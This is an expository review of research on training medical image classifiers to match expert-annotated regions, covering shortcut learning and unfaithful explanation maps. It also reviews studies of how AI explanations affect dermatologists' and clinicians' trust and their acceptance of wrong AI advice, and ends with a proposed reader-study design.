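- **Two gradient penalties** discouraged attribution outside the mask. One was GradMask, which uses the difference between the two class scores, and the other was the penalty of Ross and colleagues.

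The table gives averages over ten training runs. The IoU compares the mask with the pixels that have the largest gradients.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: IoU | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Matched features | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial features | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
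| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The AUC of 0.20 is far below the 0.50 expected from guessing because the shortcut led to wrong predictions on the test images. Training with matched features raised the AUC to 0.68, the best result for pneumonia, although overlap with the radiologists' boxes fell slightly. GradMask gave the best overlap, but its network did no better than guessing. For the enlarged heart, two methods improved both AUC and overlap, but training on masked images gave the highest AUC, with slightly worse overlap than ordinary training.

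The same researchers did find a strong relationship in a toy task, where networks counted crosses and a small box in the corner indicated the answer, but the relationship disappeared on the X-rays. They suggest that a filter learned inside the mask can respond to similar patterns outside it, and that a network can still use a shortcut inside the mask.

Training on masked images also lowered performance when beam direction was not correlated with disease. The AUC for pneumonia was 0.50, compared with 0.76 for ordinary training. Viviano and colleagues caution that their samples were small and the shifts between their training and test data were extreme, so the results do not rule out a closer relationship in other settings.

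### Clothing on photographic backgrounds

X-rays have the drawback that nobody knows every shortcut in them. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) built images in which they controlled everything, by pasting small pictures of clothing, such as coats and shoes, onto photographs of animals and vehicles. The network had to identify which of ten kinds of clothing each image contained, and the outline of the clothing served as the expert mask.

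Each dataset had one of three shortcuts, or none:

- a coloured square in the top left corner, which resembles a sticker or a marker
- a background that went with the type of clothing, such as a particular animal behind most of the coats
- a colour cast over the whole picture, like the tint of one clinic's camera

The shortcut agreed with the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. In one set of 5,000 test images it agreed equally often, and in another only 10% of the time, which is chance for ten classes. Dembinsky and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, with each of the four objectives and with all four combined. They measured the results in four ways:

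| Property | Measure |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Accuracy when the shortcut is random |
| Reliance | Accuracy on the object alone minus accuracy on the shortcut alone |
| Plausibility | Share of attribution inside the object's outline |
| Faithfulness | A variant of the deletion test that removes the highest-ranked pixels first, then repeats with the lowest-ranked first |

Ordinary training made the models rely on the shortcut, as intended. As the shortcut became stronger, accuracy rose on test images that had it and fell on those where it was random, especially for the square and the colour cast.

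Invariance and alignment, the two objectives that constrain the map, raised the share of attribution inside the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with a random shortcut by at most 1.6 points on average. Sufficiency, which trains on object-only copies, raised this accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but improved the maps only modestly. It also produced the clearest shift in reliance from the shortcut to the object. The uncertainty objective rarely helped, and the benefits of the four objectives did not add up when all were used together.

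These gains are probably somewhat overstated. For each objective, the researchers tried five values of λ and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the random-shortcut test images. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut couldn't choose λ this way. The gains also came mostly where the shortcut was strong, and the objectives made hardly any difference when the training data had no shortcut. Several of the improvements came with lower accuracy on images where the shortcut still worked. That loss isn't necessarily a fault, since using the shortcut improves a network's accuracy on those images.

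As in the skin experiments, the improvement in the maps was partly specific to the explanation method used in training. Training constrained plain gradients, and maps from the closely related Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad also improved. The improvement was weaker and less consistent for occlusion maps, LIME and SHAP, which instead cover parts of the image.

### Why a colour cast resists masking

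Sufficiency worked best for the coloured square and for strongly correlated backgrounds, because keeping only the object removes both. A colour cast also covers the object. If nearly all the coats have a green tint, the cut-out coat is still green, and the network can still identify it by colour. Training on the object-only copy encourages this shortcut almost as much as training on the original picture does.

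Constraining the attribution map has the same problem. A melanoma classifier that relies on the tint of a clinic's camera can detect that tint in the mole itself. All its attribution could then lie inside the dermatologist's outline, and the penalty for attribution outside it would be zero.

Rieger and colleagues had seen something similar with handwritten digits. When a grey square in the corner revealed the digit, an ordinary network got 60% of the test digits right, and each of three penalties raised this to between 97% and 99%. When each digit had its own colour and the colours changed in the test images, the ordinary network got 0.2% right. The gradient penalty did not improve on that, a second method reached 10%, the same as guessing, and Rieger and colleagues' own method reached 31%. Their method penalised the contribution of single pixels, which can carry colour but not shape.

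They point out that converting the digits to grey would have solved the problem. Converting photographs of moles to grey would also remove colour, the C in the ABCD rule. Randomly shifting the tint of each whole training photograph is more promising because it largely preserves the colour differences within a lesion.

### Better behaviour with a less faithful map

Faithfulness did not improve along with the other measures. When the background matched the clothing 95% of the time, the sufficiency objective made the convolutional network more accurate and more reliant on the object, but the faithfulness score fell for all six attribution methods. When the coloured square matched the clothing equally often, the combined objective improved accuracy, reliance on the object and plausibility, but faithfulness fell again.

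Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training changed the map more than it changed the network's reliance on the coloured square. In a hypothetical example, a network draws 80% of its evidence from the square and 20% from the coat, and its map shows this accurately. After training, the network draws 40% from the square and 60% from the coat, while the map assigns 5% to the square and 95% to the coat. The network has improved, but the map now understates its reliance on the square by 35 percentage points.

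Faithful maps are also easier to produce when a network relies on a simple shortcut. If the network depends almost entirely on one small square, a map only has to locate that square to rank the pixels well. Ranking them well is harder when the network uses the whole shape of a coat.

### What a match is worth after training for it

Dembinsky and colleagues connect their results to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. In the invented group of sound and shortcut networks, a match raised the probability that a network was sound from 50% to only 53%. If training for a match raises the match rate from 90% to 99% for sound networks and from 80% to 98% for shortcut networks, the probability after a match is barely above 50%.

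An evaluator should therefore check whether agreement with experts was a training target before treating it as evidence. If it was, the match shows that training changed the maps as intended, and only separate tests of the network's behaviour can show that it relies on the right features. Scoring the maps on new photographs is not such a test, because the network has learned to produce matching maps for those too. Using a different attribution method helps somewhat, but the two methods may share a fault. Stronger tests remove or insert the suspected shortcut, or measure accuracy on photographs where the shortcut no longer predicts the diagnosis.

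In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained networks to detect 14 abnormalities in chest X-rays and penalised attribution outside the radiologists' boxes for each one. The maps can change a lot with this training. For one network, the share of attribution inside the boxes rose from 0.140 to 0.625. Average precision, which measures how well a network ranks images with an abnormality above those without it, improved for three of the four networks and hardly changed for the fourth. Each configuration had only one training run, and the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the study can't show whether the networks stopped using a shortcut. Faruqui and Dubey say that the higher share is not direct evidence of faithfulness.

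The vocabulary in this field can hide the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) call agreement with the boxes "spatial faithfulness", although this agreement measures plausibility. Developers have also used an overlap loss to train a melanoma system that dermatologists later tried.

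Studies that report higher accuracy after training also need a control. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested two training methods on software that answers questions about pictures. Training with regions marked by people raised test accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% with one method and 49.1% with the other. Random regions gave 48.1% and 49.1%, and regions people had judged irrelevant did equally well. Whichever regions were used, the training penalty helped by making it harder for the software to guess the usual answer from the wording of the question.

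Rieger and colleagues' method may have a similar weakness. When Friedrich and colleagues used it on digits with grey squares, correct masks raised accuracy by 18.2 points, while masks that covered neither the digit nor the square raised it by 17.8.

A developer who credits the experts for an improvement should therefore repeat the training with random masks of the same size. *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (2026) includes this control and reports better accuracy and overlap with the experts' masks. Ying and colleagues ran the same comparison on computer-generated scenes whose usual answers differed between training and test questions. Accuracy rose from 36.8% to 43.8% with correct masks and fell to 33.3% with random ones.

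### When the mask marks the true cause

Ying and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence for this kind of training. They sorted individual predictions by how faithful and how plausible their explanations were. Among the most faithful explanations, the probability of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility was almost unrelated to accuracy. Accuracy can therefore improve when a map moves towards the right region, provided the map reflects what the network uses.

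The mask also has to contain the evidence that determines the answer and exclude the shortcut. The grey squares met this condition because each lay apart from the digit and the researchers knew where it was. Dembinsky and colleagues give an example from engineering, where software finds the tip of a crack in a material. The target maps were based on the physical stress around the crack, which causes its behaviour, rather than on where a person would look.

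An outline of a mole meets the condition less well. It excludes a ruler beside the lesion but includes ink on the rim and the camera's tint. It can also exclude useful evidence. *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) notes that isolating the lesion does not always improve classification, and that redness or pigment in the surrounding skin can help diagnosis. A network trained to ignore everything outside the outline could not use the surrounding sun damage that helps identify actinic keratosis.

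Dermatologists who mark such regions for training should therefore include surrounding skin where it has diagnostic value, and developers should allow for errors in the marks. Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty to deleting the marked pixels partly because a penalty still lets the network use a wrongly excluded region if doing so improves its predictions enough.

The figures from the clothing images can't be assumed to hold for melanoma. Each clothing image had an exact outline and at most one planted shortcut, while a dermoscopic photograph may have several unknown shortcuts that overlap with the signs on the checklist. The researchers also constrained only one kind of map during training and did not tune the combined objective as a whole. They say the experiment still needs to be repeated with natural shortcuts in settings such as medical imaging.

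## How matching explanations affect clinicians' trust and accuracy

A dermatologist can't run experiments on a classifier during an appointment, so the explanation on the screen is often the only evidence of why it flagged a lesion as melanoma. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested how such explanations affect clinicians. They trained a classifier to explain its diagnoses in dermatologists' terms. Then 116 clinicians diagnosed the same lesions three times: without help, with the classifier's diagnoses, and with its diagnoses and explanations.

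### A classifier built to match

Chanda and colleagues used 3,611 images of melanomas and moles with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses from HAM10000, a public collection of dermoscopic photographs. Fourteen dermatologists received the images together with the diagnoses, chose the signs that explained each diagnosis from a fixed list, and outlined each sign on the image. The melanoma signs included grey patterns, thick branched lines and black dots near the edge, and the mole signs included a single pattern in a single colour. The team disclosed the diagnoses so that misdiagnoses would not spoil the annotations, but this created a risk that the dermatologists would find signs to fit the diagnosis they had been given.

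The network predicts which signs are present, and a fixed rule gives a diagnosis of melanoma if the network detects at least two melanoma signs. The listed signs therefore determine the diagnosis, which is an advantage over a heatmap added afterwards. But the list doesn't show what in the photograph led the network to predict a sign. For example, an output labelled "grey patterns" could respond partly to ink.

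Training also rewarded overlap between the network's Grad-CAM maps and the dermatologists' outlines, with a weight of ten to one:

$$\text{loss}=1\times\text{sign loss}+10\times(1-\text{Dice})$$

For a single sign, a map with a Dice score of 0.5 adds 5 to this loss, while giving a sign that is present a probability of 0.80 adds 0.22. Training therefore strongly favored maps that look right.

For comparison, Chanda and colleagues trained a network of the same type without the annotations. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on moles. They also compared both networks' maps with regions that the 116 clinicians had outlined while diagnosing without help.

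| Measure | Network trained to match | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 80% (ordinary network) |
| Overlap of regions with clinicians (Dice) | 0.48 | 0.39 (ordinary network) |
| Average attribution inside the lesion, divided by the average outside | 35.9 | 4.1 (ordinary network) |
| Overlap of listed signs with clinicians (Dice) | 0.27 | 0.28 (one clinician with another) |

The network's signs agreed with a clinician's about as well as another clinician's did, but that is a low standard. Two people who each list three signs and share only one have a Dice score of 0.33. The network and the clinician had a Dice score of 0.46 when both diagnosed melanoma and 0.23 when both diagnosed a mole.

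In a blog post also called *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, a member of the team took the alignment to mean that the network and the clinicians "decided based on the same tumor features". An average overlap of 0.27 does not support that, and even perfect overlap would show only that they reported the same features. The ordinary network also reached a region overlap of 0.39 without being trained on outlines, so much of the specially trained network's 0.48 did not depend on its special training.

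### Does the overlap count against shortcuts?

Chanda and colleagues call the overlap "a first reassurance" that the network does not rely on spurious correlations. They add that common artefacts almost always lie around the lesion rather than on it. From the attribution ratios, they conclude that the ordinary network had learned false associations more often.

This gives the overlap too much weight, because overlap was a training target. The clothing experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues showed that such training can change the maps much more than it changes what the network relies on. Colour casts and ink on the rim can also fall inside the outlines that the training rewarded.

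The accuracy figures provide no separate evidence of sounder reasoning. The two networks differed by one percentage point, and each estimate has a confidence interval about 11 points wide. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, so a shortcut would probably still work on them.

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested a later version of the classifier on photographs from a new clinic. They kept the overlap loss and added training images without annotations. On images from the original sources, this classifier had a balanced accuracy of 86.5%, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary network. On images from the new clinic, which had supplied no training data, the classifier scored 76.9% and the ordinary network 77.1%. If the overlap loss had removed shortcuts that fail elsewhere,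 the benefit should have been clearest at the new clinic, but the advantage disappeared there. The confidence intervals are too wide to rule out a modest benefit.

The 2024 paper offers evidence besides the overlap. In a pixel-randomisation test, the researchers scrambled the pixels that Grad-CAM marked as important and measured how much the network's output changed. They repeated this with many cut-offs and concluded that the explanations remained faithful. This is a form of deletion test, so it cannot distinguish whether the network relied on ink or pigment when both are in the same place. The supplement also gives examples of the network's robustness on images with artefacts, but these can't show how often an artefact changes the diagnosis. The researchers could have measured that by adding rulers or ink to their test images.

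Chanda and colleagues also argue that familiar explanations are practical because users can check them. If the explanation lists white lines in the lower left of a lesion and the dermatologist finds none, she has a specific reason to doubt the diagnosis. The researchers accept that the network may miss useful patterns that people cannot see, but consider the tradeoff worthwhile in melanoma diagnosis. Their argument is sound but limited, because a dermatologist who does find the white lines has confirmed only that they exist, not that the network responded to them.

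### More trust, but little more accuracy

The participants were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 dermatologists in training and one specialist nurse. Each diagnosed 14 different lesions, half of them melanomas, plus one unannounced repeat. The three rounds were at least two weeks apart. The trust and confidence scores in the table are weighted averages of the paper's separate figures for the classifier's certain and uncertain predictions.

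| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10) | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the AI's diagnosis (1 to 10) | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The AI's diagnoses clearly improved clinicians' accuracy. Adding explanations raised it by a further 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). According to the blog post, the team had expected a gain.

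The paper reports that explanations raised trust by 17.5% and confidence by 12.3%, both highly significant. The average scores rose by much less, about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, or 3.5%. The reported percentages are probably larger because the researchers calculated the percentage change in each rating and then averaged those changes. For example, if one rating rises from 4 to 8 and another falls from 8 to 4, the changes of +100% and −50% average +25%, although the average rating is still 6. The increase in trust is probably real but small.

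Whether the clinician agreed with the diagnosis mattered far more. Average trust was 7.55 when they agreed with the AI and 4.80 when they disagreed. The classifier's certainty had no visible effect on trust, even though the explanations described the evidence for a sign as strong or weak. Average trust was 6.95 for certain predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones. Readers who were using the explanations to decide when to trust the AI should have trusted the certain predictions more.

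Chanda and colleagues also examined whether participants trusted the classifier more when it listed the signs they had chosen in the first round. When the participant and the classifier both diagnosed melanoma, trust and overlap had a weak correlation of 0.23. For moles the correlation was −0.10, so trust was slightly lower when the overlap was greater. The researchers attribute this to the label "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that resembles a melanoma. One of the annotating dermatologists had chosen it for most of the moles, so it became the network's most common explanation for a mole, and many participants disagreed with it.

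Agreement with the AI's wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 percentage points, from 63.0% to 67.9%, but the confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9. The study therefore does not demonstrate this harm, though a large one remains possible. The classifier is right about 81% of the time, so a participant would have seen only two or three errors among the 14 lesions.

Everyone saw the explanations in the last round, so familiarity with the lesions, the survey or the AI could also have raised trust and confidence. A group that received AI diagnoses without explanations in both later rounds would have shown how much these scores rise anyway.

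Studies in other fields also commonly measure self-reported trust. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, experts reported more trust in 86.7% of evaluations after seeing Grad-CAM maps, but the researchers treat expert agreement as evidence of plausibility only.

### The eye-tracking study

In a 2025 study, the team had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 lesions, first with AI support but no explanations and, at least two weeks later, with both. Average balanced accuracy rose significantly, by 2.8 points, from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and did not change for 22.

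Some participants recorded their eye movements with a webcam, and 25 wore a dedicated device. The gain was 3.2 points in the webcam group and 2.3 points in the device group. The device group's gain was not significant, but with so few people in that group, the two results are compatible.

Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference from 2024. The new classifier was more accurate, and participants no longer had to rate their trust and confidence. The screen also showed only the explanation the classifier was most confident about, whereas the earlier system could show several, including doubtful ones. If this last change helped, a short explanation may work better than a complete one. But the study made all three changes at once. Participants also saw the explanations in the second round again, with the same lesions in the same order, so they may have remembered some of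 them. The researchers cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly, but it comes from radiology.

The eye movements are clearer evidence of effort than of good judgement. With explanations, dermatologists' eyes stopped at an average of 22.7 points when they disagreed with the classifier and 16.7 when they agreed. With plain AI, the averages were 19.6 and 14.2. Dermatologists evidently spend longer on a diagnosis they dispute, so they may give less scrutiny to a wrong diagnosis with a convincing explanation. When the researchers looked only at cases where the classifier was wrong, they found no significant difference between plain AI and AI with explanations.

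Explanations have not reliably improved accuracy in other specialties either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding SmoothGrad heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

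Averaging results across correct and incorrect AI advice can hide opposite effects. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated the two kinds of advice in two experiments, one with 623 lay people and one with 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

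The lay participants each judged whether 12 lesions were melanomas or moles. The AI was right on ten and wrong on two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation: a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or text written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows the change in accuracy with AI help, in percentage points.

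| What the participant saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The effects rank in the same order of size in every column, but their sign reverses when the AI is wrong. Written explanations helped most when the AI's advice was correct and did the most harm when it was incorrect. The heatmap made little difference compared with the prediction alone.

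Written explanations had the best overall result because the AI was right five times out of six. At a clinic where its shortcut no longer works, the AI might be right only half the time. If people there responded to right and wrong advice as they did in the experiment, the average effect of a written explanation would be (13.4 − 21.1)/2 = −3.9 points, the worst of the four options. The average effect of the prediction alone would be −3.0 points.

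One of the wrong explanations matched the checklist almost perfectly. The AI had classified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the language model's explanation cited the mole's symmetry, colour and border, including that one half did not match the other. Xu and colleagues found that the written explanations rarely contained invented signs and more often cited ones that were ambiguous or only partly present, which is easy to do with moles. The language model wrote its text after a separate classifier had made the prediction, so the text could sound medically sensible whatever the classifier had based its prediction on. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

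The physicians had a harder task, typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each image from among many skin diseases. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and written explanations by 17.7, but the difference was not significant. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any kind of explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's errors.

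The evidence that physicians resisted the AI's wrong advice is weaker than it seems, because their accuracy was already too low to fall much. A doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but accuracy stays the same. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answer would test resistance more directly.

Xu and colleagues compared the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task. More of the students were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was right. This supports the idea that experience protects people from deferring to the AI, but the definition also includes anyone who could not have diagnosed the difficult cases alone.

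Written explanations had one clear benefit for the physicians, whose confidence tracked their accuracy better with them than without AI (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08). Among physicians with written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first than when they made a diagnosis before seeing it.

### A biased model with visible warning signs

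The skin studies did not establish why the AI made its errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues used models with a known fault. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

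Each clinician assessed two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw heatmaps. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows the change from that in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
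|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the lost points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even the top of that range would leave a loss of about 4 points.

The clinicians had a fair chance of noticing the fault from these heatmaps. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one from a model that the researchers trained to predict age but presented as a pneumonia detector. The heatmap highlights bones and other areas outside the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, yet some clinicians diagnosed it.

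Jabbour and colleagues' result seriously weakens the view that doctors will catch a model's shortcut by looking at the explanation. Their clinicians often failed to act on heatmaps that highlighted the wrong part of the body. If a model relied on ink on a mole's rim, doctors would not see even that warning sign, because the highlighted area would be part of the mole. They would probably do no better in that case, but none of these experiments tested this directly.

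### Designing a reader study that could detect the harm

A direct test needs cases where a shortcut demonstrably caused the AI's error but the explanation still looks right. Few studies come close. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* (Allen, Yawson and colleagues, 2024) found that only 3 of 93 relevant papers from 2023 on AI for melanoma compared dermatologists' performance with and without AI. Some studies of explanations exclude AI errors altogether. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice and recommends that later work examine wrong advice.

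**Choosing the cases.** Researchers can find suitable errors by repeating the pen-mark experiment and keeping the moles that the classifier classifies correctly without ink and incorrectly with it. A separate group of dermatologists then rates the explanations without knowing which predictions are wrong. The study uses the errors whose explanations they approve.

Ink mostly causes false alarms. Missed melanomas are more dangerous, so the study also needs cases where a shortcut, such as a coloured patch or a shift in tint, makes the classifier miss one. It should also include ordinary errors and plenty of correct predictions, so that readers can't learn to reject any image with ink in it.

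Every reader should see some lesions with the prediction alone and others, randomly chosen, with an explanation as well. No reader needs to see the same lesion twice, which avoids the problem of the fixed order in the studies by Chanda and colleagues. A third condition could add a stock explanation unrelated to the classifier, such as an outline of the lesion and a list of common melanoma signs. If this raises trust as much as the real explanation does, trust does not depend on what the explanation reveals about the classifier.

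In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers set a precedent by shuffling the explanations for ten cases without telling the clinicians. Random assignment is also practical with doctors. An experiment in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* divided 101 physicians among three formats of AI advice and a control group that received none.

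**Measuring rejection.** The main result should be how often readers follow wrong advice:

$$\text{harm}=P(\text{follow}\mid\text{wrong advice, matching explanation})-P(\text{follow}\mid\text{wrong advice, no explanation})$$

Overall accuracy can improve while this harm grows. In the invented results below, readers choose between melanoma and mole, so a reader who follows wrong advice always makes an error.

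| | No explanation | Matching explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Readers follow correct advice | 85% | 92% |
| Readers follow wrong advice | 60% | 72% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | 76.0% | 79.2% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | 62.5% | 60.0% |

The second row shows that readers have become worse at rejecting errors, and the fourth shows the harm this could do at a clinic where the classifier performs badly. A study that reported only the third row would miss both problems and recommend the explanation.

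Clinicians should record a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer. Researchers can then count how many switched from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one, which they can't tell from accuracy alone. But answering first may itself make clinicians less likely to switch, as the results of Xu and colleagues suggest, so a random half should see the AI's answer first if that is how the clinic will use it. Researchers should also ask what the clinician would do with the lesion, because leaving a melanoma in place is much worse for a patient than removing a harmless mole. Chanda and colleagues let participants choose between leaving a mole and removing it, but merged the two answers when they calculated accuracy.

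The confidence interval in the 2024 study implies that, with 116 readers, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about 9 points in agreement with wrong advice. Detecting an increase of 4.8 points with the same probability would take roughly 375 readers, each seeing as many AI errors as the readers in that study.

Showing each reader a higher proportion of AI errors is cheaper than recruiting more readers, but it can change their behaviour. Readers who notice that the AI is often wrong will start to distrust all of its advice, even when its explanation is convincing. The lay experiment's rate of two errors in 12 cases is closer to how a good classifier performs in use. Researchers can keep that rate and still collect more errors by having each reader diagnose more lesions over several sessions.

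A study can find no significant harm without showing that the explanations are safe. Researchers should decide in advance how large an increase in the rate at which readers follow the AI's errors they would accept, and call the explanations safe only if the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. If the limit were 3 points, the 2024 interval would far exceed it, with an upper end of 10.9. Even if explanations had no effect, a study with the same design and number of errors per reader would need nearly 1,000 readers to have an 80% chance of meeting that limit.
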